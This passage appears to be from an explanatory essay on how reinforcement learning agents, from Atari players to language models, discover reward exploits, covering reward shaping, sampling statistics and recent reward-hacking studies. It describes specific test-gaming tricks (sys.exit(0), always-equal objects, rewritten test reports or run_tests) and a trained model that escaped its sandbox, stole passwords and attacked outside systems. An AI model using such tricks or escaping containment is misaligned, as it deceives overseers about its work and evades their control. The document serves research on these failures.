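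When the team made the bonus ten times as large, the agent did almost nothing but explore, avoiding battles and menus to save steps for walking. It beat the first important opponent in 4 per cent of episodes, down from 99 per cent at the normal setting.

### What brings an exploit within reach

These exploits either start close to what the agent already does or give a small reward at each step, and most do both. The kangaroo that punches and the boat that hits a target are already doing a small part of the exploit. Training strengthens such common behaviour quickly, because the rate of reinforcement depends on the square of the behaviour's probability.

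An agent can learn an exploit even if one of its steps loses points, provided the behaviour is common enough. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) reports that value-based agents in this fighting game consistently learned to trick the computer's character into killing itself. The agent moved to the edge of the stage and let the opponent start a two-hit attack, taking a small penalty when the first hit landed. The reward came soon enough afterwards that the trick was still worth learning. In Pitfall, by contrast, the treasure may come minutes after the losses. Actor-critic agents (a kind of policy gradient agent) trained on the same fighting game never took up the trick and fought much as people do, so whether an agent learns even a nearby exploit may depend on the learning method.

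Repeated runs tend to find the same nearby strategies and miss the rest. In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery*, Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues (2026) looked for weaknesses in the goalkeeper of the ice hockey game NHL 26. They trained an attacker 20 times from scratch with an actor-critic method, rewarding it for scoring goals, moving the puck closer to the net and taking promising shots. In nine runs the attacker ended up using a snapshot from the left side of the goal, and in the other eleven it used a backhand shot from the right.

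They then trained agents one after another, and gave each new agent no reward for scoring in a way that an earlier one had found. Two such series of agents found both original strategies and eight more. In an early trial of this method, six of the strategies matched exploits that human testers had discovered in sessions lasting hours.

This matters to anyone who tests agents by running them repeatedly, because the earlier limit of about 14 per cent per run after 20 failures holds only while the higher-scoring strategies remain available. Once a developer fixes those, the next run may settle on a strategy that no earlier run had come close to finding. Fuchs and colleagues also warn that an exploit's absence from a second series of runs does not prove that a fix has worked, since two series with the same goalkeeper found somewhat different strategies.

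### Ten choices with and without rewards on the way

The earlier illustration, here with ten choices that are each right with probability 1/14, extends to any spacing of rewards. If the agent learns to repeat each rewarded stretch every time, then, not counting the practice this takes, a reward after every k choices gives

expected tries = (10/k) × 14ᵏ.

| Choices between rewards | Expected tries |
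|---|---|
| 10 | 290 billion |
| 5 | 1.1 million |
| 2 | 980 |
| 1 | 140 |

The first extra reward, halfway along, makes by far the largest difference. The number of decisions between an action and an informative reward is sometimes called the reward horizon. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the term to work by Laud and DeJong in 2003.

Now suppose the task also contains an exploit that shares its first six choices with the intended route and then needs two different ones. With no rewards on the way, an agent needs 14⁸ tries to find it, or about 1.5 billion. If the designer rewards each correct choice on the intended route, the agent learns the first six in about 84 tries and can then find the other two by chance in about 196 more, for a total of about 280. The agent would probably learn the intended seventh choice first, which would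 make the exploit rarer again, but the designer can no longer assume that the agent won't find it.

The extra rewards can also be exploited. If the agent can collect the first one repeatedly, as the boat could with its targets, it needs only 14 tries to find an endless source of points.

### The trade-off in adding rewards

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate progress. It speeds up learning but also lets the agent find more exploits. Without these rewards, an agent finds neither the intended behaviour nor a distant exploit, like the robot arm that trained for a billion frames without receiving any reward.

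This is why Ecoffet and colleagues warn that dense rewards are a common cause of *reward hacking*, another name for such exploits, as when the robot drives through a wall to reach a coffee machine. The same reward can also fail without an exploit, by leading the robot into a dead end. They therefore argue for better exploration, since an agent that explores well enough can learn from a simple sparse reward.

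NetHack shows why designers add rewards anyway. Victory is easy to detect, but Dharna and colleagues note that it happens too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Researchers therefore usually train on the game's score, which counts monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels killing monsters instead of going deeper.

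Shaping has had a similar effect in Montezuma's Revenge. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses agents that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 with a learned reward function. The function gave reward when a real reward seemed likely to follow, so it also rewarded the agent for reaching the top of a ladder on the way to the key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, an agent moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding, collecting learned reward without catching him.

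Sparse rewards can have nearby exploits too, so the trade-off is not a strict rule. Dharna and colleagues give two examples from small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Agents rewarded for damaging enemy units let the enemies' shields recover so that they could damage them again. Agents trained without such shaping ran out of the area where they controlled their units, and the game's built-in computer player then took over and fought quite competently for them. Leaving the battlefield takes no skill, so even an agent rewarded only for the outcome could find this exploit by chance.

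Reward shaping can also stop agents from using an exploit. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* reports that in Kangaroo, adding a reward based on the distance between mother and joey led agents to climb up and complete the level. This worked because the designers already knew what the agents were doing wrong.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

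There is a well-known reply to the worry about shaping. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a certain form of extra reward never changes which policy is best. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. The agent is paid for moving to a state with a higher potential and charged for moving back down.

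The proof rests on the fact that these payments cancel. Over an episode of T steps, with each payment discounted to its value at the start, every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent did. This shifts every policy's return from s₀ by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change.

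With γ at 0.99, if the agent on the ladder gets 1 point for every time step it spends on the top rung, it can earn a discounted total of 100 by staying there forever. If the top rung instead has a potential of 1 and everything below it has a potential of 0, the agent earns 0.99 when it arrives and loses 0.01 for each time step it stays. The discounted losses also add up to 0.99, so arriving and staying forever earns a total of 0. Driving in circles would also earn nothing, for the same reason.

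Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) restates: no other form of shaping can guarantee an unchanged best policy unless the designer knows more about how the environment works. Many commonly used rewards take these other forms. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a bonus given only once for a milestone cannot be collected in a loop but can still change which route the agent prefers, and that a bonus given at every step can make it worthwhile to delay the end of the episode.

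The guarantee has conditions that are easy to break. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in tasks that end, the potential has to be zero in every final state. Otherwise an agent could gain by ending the episode in a high-potential state, for instance by dying next to the goal. Researchers have also tried to convert any extra reward into this safe form, but *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) cites a 2022 demonstration that one such method can change the best policy.

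A more basic limit is that the theorem preserves whatever policy was best before shaping, even if it is an exploit. DeepMind (2020) describes the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy because it was not based on a potential. That is true if the real reward was for finishing the race. But the agent trained only on the game's score, and under that score circling already beat finishing. Adding potential-based rewards to that score would have kept circling as the best policy, and a well-chosen potential might have helped the agent learn it sooner.

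The theorem also concerns the best policy, and an agent in training may end up with a different one. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) notes that a badly chosen potential can slow learning without limit and steer exploration away from useful places. According to *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, even adding the same constant to every potential affects how an agent learns, although the best policy stays the same. The guarantee does not keep an agent out of dangerous states while it is learning.

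*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) shows that a learned policy can be far from the best one, using a capped reward instead of a potential. PPO agents could earn a rare reward for reaching a goal and a frequent, capped reward for keeping three needs low. A "tamper" action reset all three needs at once. Because of the cap, agents had no incentive to give up the goal for tampering, but they often did anyway. Agents that acted almost at random already collected most of the capped reward by tampering, and these frequent small rewards probably obscured the rare large one. A modest penalty for each use of the tamper action was enough to solve the problem.

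## Agents that start from a pretrained language model

An untrained Atari agent presses buttons at random, so at first it reaches only what random presses are likely to produce. A language model, by contrast, can already write working programs and pages of algebra when reinforcement learning begins. It is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it learned these skills through *pretraining* on a huge collection of writing and computer code.

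The Python command sys.exit(0) ends a program and reports success. In a carelessly built coding test, a wrong program that contains this command can pass because it stops before the test checks any answers. Someone typing at random from 95 characters would produce the command's 11 characters in a row about once in 6 × 10²¹ attempts. A language model has been trained on many ordinary programs that contain the command, so the only unlikely step left is to use it where a test would otherwise fail.

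Exploration has changed much less. During training, the model writes several answers to each prompt, a program scores them, and a policy gradient makes the better answers more likely. The model still explores by sampling from its own probabilities, so its exploration is undirected. The same definition of distance applies, with an answer in place of an episode.

Pretraining helps much more with finding some rewards than others. *TextAtari* (2025) tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on Atari games described in words. In more than 90 per cent of the scenarios, they scored less than a tenth as much as a human. Game manuals and expert demonstrations more than doubled their scores on average. These models were small even then, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Still, a model that readily finds an exploit in Python can clearly be unlikely to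 find a treasure that takes thousands of joystick moves to reach.

### Counting what a model can reach

Researchers measure what a model can reach with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers succeeds. If each answer succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In 100,000 answers, a behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10,000 comes up ten times on average, and the chance of seeing it at least once is 99.995 per cent. For a behaviour with a probability of 1 in a trillion, that chance is 1 in 10 million.

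A single training run can produce answers on this scale. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained small language models on coding problems 325 times and recorded more than 19.3 million answers, or about 59,000 per run. If probabilities stayed constant during training, a behaviour with a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing in each answer would occur in 99.7 per cent of such runs, and one with a 1 in a million chance would occur in about 6 per cent. The rarer behaviour would still almost certainly occur in at least one of the 325 runs.

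Pass@k depends on the sampling budget k, so it cannot separate possible behaviours from impossible ones. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that if k is astronomically large, even sampling tokens uniformly at random would produce a correct solution.

### How much the base model must already cover

The model that training starts from is the *base model*. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove how much it must already be able to do for training to be efficient. They define the *coverage coefficient*

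C = max π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x),

where π₀(y|x) is the probability that the base model gives answer y to prompt x, π\* is the best policy that training could reach, and the maximum runs over all prompts and answers. If the best policy gives some answer half the time and the base model gives it once in a million attempts, C is at least 500,000. It is roughly the number of answers one has to draw from the base model before a very good one turns up by chance.

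The "best" policy here is the one that maximises the reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the base model, a measure of how much the two policies differ. This policy can make no answer more than exp(R/β) times as likely as it was in the base model, where R is the largest possible reward. With R at 1 and β at 0.1, the limit is about 22,000, so an exploit that starts at 1 in a trillion could rise to about 1 in 45 million at most. With β at 0.02, the limit is about 5 × 10²¹, which rules out almost nothing, and some researchers drop the penalty altogether.

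A standard method that explores only by sampling needs feedback on a number of answers that grows at least in proportion to the smaller of C and exp(R/β). Methods that deliberately seek out informative answers can avoid this. One needs feedback that grows with d²/ε², where d is the number of adjustable parameters and ε is the acceptable shortfall in reward, regardless of how poor the base model's coverage is.

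Besides getting feedback, an algorithm has to generate the answers to be graded. Foster and colleagues prove that every algorithm in their framework, directed or not, must in the worst case draw about as many samples from the model as the smaller of C and exp(R/β). Directed exploration can therefore reduce how often someone has to grade an answer, but it cannot make up for a base model that almost never produces a good one. Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, needs little feedback and a number of samples at most polynomial in C.

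The proofs cover simplified models in which training in effect adjusts only the last layer, and they describe the worst case. As with the Atari games, partial rewards can lead a model to an answer it would almost never have produced in a single attempt.

### Whether training finds anything new

Yue and colleagues asked whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve problems that its base model could not. They studied training with *verifiable rewards*, in which a program checks each answer, for instance against the known solution to a mathematics problem. They compared trained models with their base models, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, coding and problems with pictures.

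The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them on every benchmark. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, but lowered the share solved at least once in 256 attempts.

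For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent, and training changes these rates to 90 per cent and zero. Average pass@1 rises from 5.5 to 45 per cent, but average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent because the model no longer solves the second problem.

Yue and colleagues conclude that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, and that training only made it more frequent. On one difficult contest, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. When the researchers read the base model's answers to the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 problems, so lucky guesses do not explain its success. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 during training helped slightly, but the base model still solved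 more problems at large k. Only *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, raised pass@k at every k, much as a human demonstration helps an Atari agent.

Other researchers disagree. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) reports Liu and colleagues' argument that prolonged training expands what a model can solve and keeps it ahead of its base model. The paper itself holds that every gain in pass@1 comes with a loss in pass@k.

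Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a falling pass@256 is poor evidence that a model has learned nothing new. Their reasoning starts from how much pass@k gains when p rises a little, which is

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

This is close to zero when k is 256 and p is more than a few per cent. If one of eight sampled answers is right, p is probably around 1/8, and pass@256 is already within about one part in 10¹⁵ of 1. Further training on that problem cannot raise pass@256, but it can still narrow the range of answers the model gives. Most training goes to such problems, so new abilities can appear while the total falls.

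Chen and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent. Early in training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number that the base model had solved.

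They also trained only on problems where all eight sampled answers had been wrong, and pass@256 then rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. An Atari agent gets only zeros until its first reward, but a wrong answer here counts as −1, so wrong answers can presumably change the policy too, by making the model less likely to repeat them.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. By the earlier formula for repeated failures, 256 wrong answers in a row rule out only success rates above about 1.2 per cent. Before training, a model may already have been solving a seemingly unsolvable problem about once in 1,000 attempts, and training then made that solution common.

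Training can also produce new abilities without teaching the model any new steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) attributes new abilities to practice on solvable problems, which makes each step more reliable. The model can then complete a long chain of reasoning whose steps were all already familiar, as on the blind cliff walk.

More recent work tends to support the view that training mainly redistributes probability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that, in arithmetic, training changes which outputs a model favours but not how it represents its errors internally. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends separating three goals that a single reward for correct answers combines: strengthening reliable solutions (which ordinary training does), keeping rare useful ones and discovering new ones.

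Even the more sceptical view is of limited reassurance about unwanted behaviour. Training can turn an exploit that a base model produces once in 1,000 answers into the model's normal behaviour, even though the exploit is not new in Yue and colleagues' sense.

### How quickly a rare exploit spreads

Some exploits need no search. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that, before any training on the tasks, leading models earned high visible rewards in small grid worlds but did badly on hidden safety goals. Reinforcement learning did not correct this. For exploits that start out rare, the question is how their starting frequency affects how quickly they spread.

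In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), Prime Intellect trained a model with 1 billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The company used a separate run of 100 steps for each word.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half had it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
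| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

"Tuesday" was appearing in 47.7 per cent of stories when training stopped. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to spread, though rare ones take longer.

The table does not support such a broad claim. All six percentages are whole multiples of 1/640, so they probably come from 640 stories, with "Tuesday" appearing in one. If so, its true starting rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 115. A run of 100 steps with 128 stories each produces 12,800 stories, so a word with a starting rate of 1 in a million would have about a 1.3 per cent chance of appearing at all.

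Within the range Prime Intellect tested, however, rarity slowed the exploit less than the two-action calculation for policy gradients suggests. In that calculation, an action that is five times rarer takes five times as long to become common. "Copper" was five times rarer than "midnight" but took 2.5 times as long, and "midnight" was five times rarer than "forgotten" but took 1.6 times as long. A word can fit into a story in many places, which may help it spread.

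Another reason a rare exploit can spread quickly in a language model is the way many training methods scale rewards. Deng and colleagues used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares answers to the same prompt. The advantage of an answer with reward r is

a = (r − μ)/σ,

where μ is the average reward in the group and σ the standard deviation. If one answer in a group of G succeeds and all the others fail equally, its advantage is √(G − 1), which is 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. The size of the reward cancels out, so a rare success gets a large push even if it earns only slightly more than the other answers.

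When an exploit is so rare that a group of G answers seldom contains two examples of it, its growth rate still depends on the square of its probability. But the scaling makes the average update toward the exploit at each step about √G times as large, so going from 16 answers per prompt to 64 roughly doubles that update.

Deng and colleagues found that sampling more answers per prompt can make exploits become dominant sooner. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems with a loophole. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the solution but didn't show the function, so the model could write its own run_tests() that passed anything. In the other, the prompt included a few example tests, so the model could write a program that just returned the expected outputs.

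They measured the first step at which at least half of all answers used an exploit. A model that cheated more often before training sometimes took much longer to reach that point than one that cheated less. The order of the problems, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate all affected the timing. Even with identical settings, the median of five runs differed from the median of five others by 23.5 per cent on average. SimHack, a simulator that Deng and colleagues fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, predicted the larger model's median with an error of 11.3 per cent.

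Part of the variation comes from competition with honest answers. Starting with easy problems made exploits appear earlier, possibly because correct solutions were rare by the time the model reached the hard ones. Prime Intellect saw something similar when it secretly rewarded the word "silver" in a writing exercise with visible rules. The word took over after 38 steps when the model had to satisfy every rule at once, which it could almost never do, and after 47 steps when the only rule was one it already satisfied. It took over after 58 to 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at following the rules.

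Deng and colleagues used SimHack to order training problems so that exploits would be delayed. In real training, exploits became dominant 96.6 per cent later on average than with four ordinary orders. Early Atari agents were kept from the treasure room curse by its location in the game, whereas how soon a model reaches a coding exploit depends partly on choices that developers make for other reasons.

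### When researchers describe the exploit first

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which reported that models that learned to exploit Anthropic's coding tasks then misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the researchers either described the exploits in the prompt or first trained the model on invented documents about them. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence about what happens after a model learns an exploit than about how likely a model is to discover one.

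Golechha and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, repeated both versions with four openly available models. They used the same three exploits: sys.exit(0), an object that evaluates as equal to whatever the test compares it with, and a file that changes the test report to "passed". Even when the prompt described the exploits and included a request not to use them, all four models learned to use them under most settings.

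In the second version, about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts described the exploits, and the prompt did not mention them. Before reinforcement learning, models trained on these documents very rarely used the exploits, and the original models never did. In two runs per model, reinforcement learning then made exploits common in both Olmo models but in neither GPT-OSS model. The team had to encourage exploration by using larger groups of answers and letting each update raise an answer's probability further. When they combined the documents with the descriptions in the prompt, all four models learned to cheat.

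These results fit the idea of distance well. Describing the exploit in the prompt brings the model close to it, and documents bring the model partway. The outcome then depends on the model and how much it explores.

A description is not always enough. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* put hints in about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters were very slow to learn to cheat, if they learned at all, unless the prompt also told them to look for exploits.

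On the other hand, forbidding an exploit can make it take over sooner. When Prime Intellect told its 1-billion-parameter model not to write about metals, "silver" took over at step 41 instead of step 64. With a larger model, it took over at step 53 with the instruction and step 66 without it. Deng and colleagues' identical runs varied so much that differences of this size need more runs to confirm.

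Public writing could have the same effect as invented documents. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that merely discuss a model's tendency to cheat can make it cheat more or less often. Golechha and colleagues think such documents could easily end up in pretraining data, and may already have done so. Unlike an Atari agent, a language model could read the online list that described the treasure room curse.

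### Exploits that emerged without a description

Models also find exploits that nobody has shown them. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), models learned without prompting to rewrite the tests for their code. They first tried and failed, then went back to solving problems honestly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. A developer who checked only during the honest phase would have concluded that the problem had gone away.

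Yudelson and Ivanov (2026), in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained two large models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding tasks that contained exploits. Both reliably learned to cheat. GPT-OSS 120b was one of the models that had failed to learn this from documents alone in Golechha and colleagues' experiment, so a model that fails to learn to cheat on one set of tasks may still learn to on another.

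In the largest of these experiments, from Anthropic, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*) trained an Opus-class model on 80 tasks from the company's real training set that they knew to be exploitable. The model learned to exploit them. They do not report how often it did so at the start, so it is unknown how far the model had to explore from its initial behavior.

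The model's later behaviour has no close parallel in the Atari experiments. In simulated security tests, it broke out of its restricted environment, stole passwords and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack. Learning nearby exploits in training had evidently also made much more distant behaviour likely.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a milder example. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on written examples and then with reinforcement learning on a number puzzle, where it could cheat by overriding the program that checks answers. On a separate set of coding problems, its rate of cheating rose from 0.03 before this training to 0.38 afterwards. There it mostly used a different exploit, writing the expected outputs of visible tests into its programs. A language model seems to learn something more general about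 cheating than an Atari agent does, since learning the treasure room curse brings an Atari agent no closer to the middle-room bug.

Comparisons between released models provide weaker evidence for the same conclusion. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 used exploits 0.6 per cent of the time and R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9 per cent of the time. Such rates depend heavily on the task and the test set-up, according to the survey.

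### Exploits too rare to count

A developer who knew how often a model produces an exploit before training could multiply that rate by the number of answers in the planned run. An expected count far below one would be good evidence that the model will not produce the exploit during the run. EleutherAI tried to estimate such rates without sampling millions of answers.

The method, called *importance sampling*, starts the model partway through its reasoning. The researchers supply an opening that leads towards the exploit and count how often the model goes on to use it. They then correct for how unlikely the model was to write that opening itself. If the model would write an opening once in a million attempts and uses the exploit in a tenth of the answers that follow, that opening alone contributes a rate of 1 in 10 million. The full estimate averages over many openings.

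EleutherAI tested this on GPT-OSS-20b at several points during supervised training, not reinforcement learning, on worked examples of exploits. At the first point, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000, so the estimate was too low by a factor of about 100,000.

The researchers had supplied openings in which the model considers cheating, but most early exploits arose without such reasoning. At one early point they found 56 exploits, and in 35 of them the reasoning contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". The model had happened to write a program that passed for the wrong reason, without trying to cheat. Deliberate cheating became common only later. An estimate that considers only the deliberate route will therefore greatly overstate how far the model is from an exploit.

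The trend in the estimates was more useful. It correctly predicted which kinds of exploit would become common, although the test mainly distinguished a model trained on exploits from models trained on ordinary data. Even a perfect estimate would cover only exploits that somebody had thought to look for.

### Saved text as an archive

The same experiment shows how much a starting point can matter for a language model. At the first point in training, GPT-OSS-20b used an exploit in about 0.03 per cent of its answers. The rate rose to 4.1 per cent when it continued from five words of reasoning by a copy that had learned to cheat, and to 18.6 per cent with 100 words, more than 600 times the original rate. Like Go-Explore's saved games, the borrowed reasoning gives the model a much better starting point without changing how it explores.

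Restoring a state is also easier in text than in a game. Mhammedi and Cohan point out that the whole state is the text written so far, so a program can return to any point by reloading the text up to there. Some methods already extend many partial answers at once and copy the most promising, usually using another model to score each reasoning step. Mhammedi and Cohan suggest replacing that score with a measure of uncertainty, as in GowU, so that the search favours unfamiliar text.

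Foster and colleagues' theory suggests how large the gain could be. Under additional assumptions, an algorithm that can return to partial answers needs the base model to cover each next token well, rather than each complete answer. If a good answer has 20 tokens and the base model gives each a probability of one half, the model produces the whole answer about once in a million attempts, even though each token's probability is only a factor of two below certainty. The algorithm still needs a way to tell which partial answers are worth continuing. Similarly, GowU failed on Montezuma's Revenge without its measure of novelty.

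*Intelligent Go-Explore* (2024) uses a pretrained language model to manage Go-Explore's archive of saved states. The model chooses which state to return to, which action to take there, and whether a new state is interesting enough to save. It needs only a short description of the task, so its choices could replace the hand-written cells that Go-Explore relied on for its highest scores. Because the search then depends on what the model rates as interesting, it may waste less time on useless actions, but it may also never try the kind of pointless-looking jump that triggers the middle-room bug.

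Some agents keep a record of their earlier attempts without an archive, because those attempts stay in the text they read. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) had models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with the hidden solution available to any model that looked for it. Three of the five models found this exploit, often only after winning and losing several games, and almost always used it again afterward. The models received no training between games. A model that reads its past failures and tries something else is no longer exploring purely at random, so estimates that assume independent attempts may overstate how long it will take to find an exploit.
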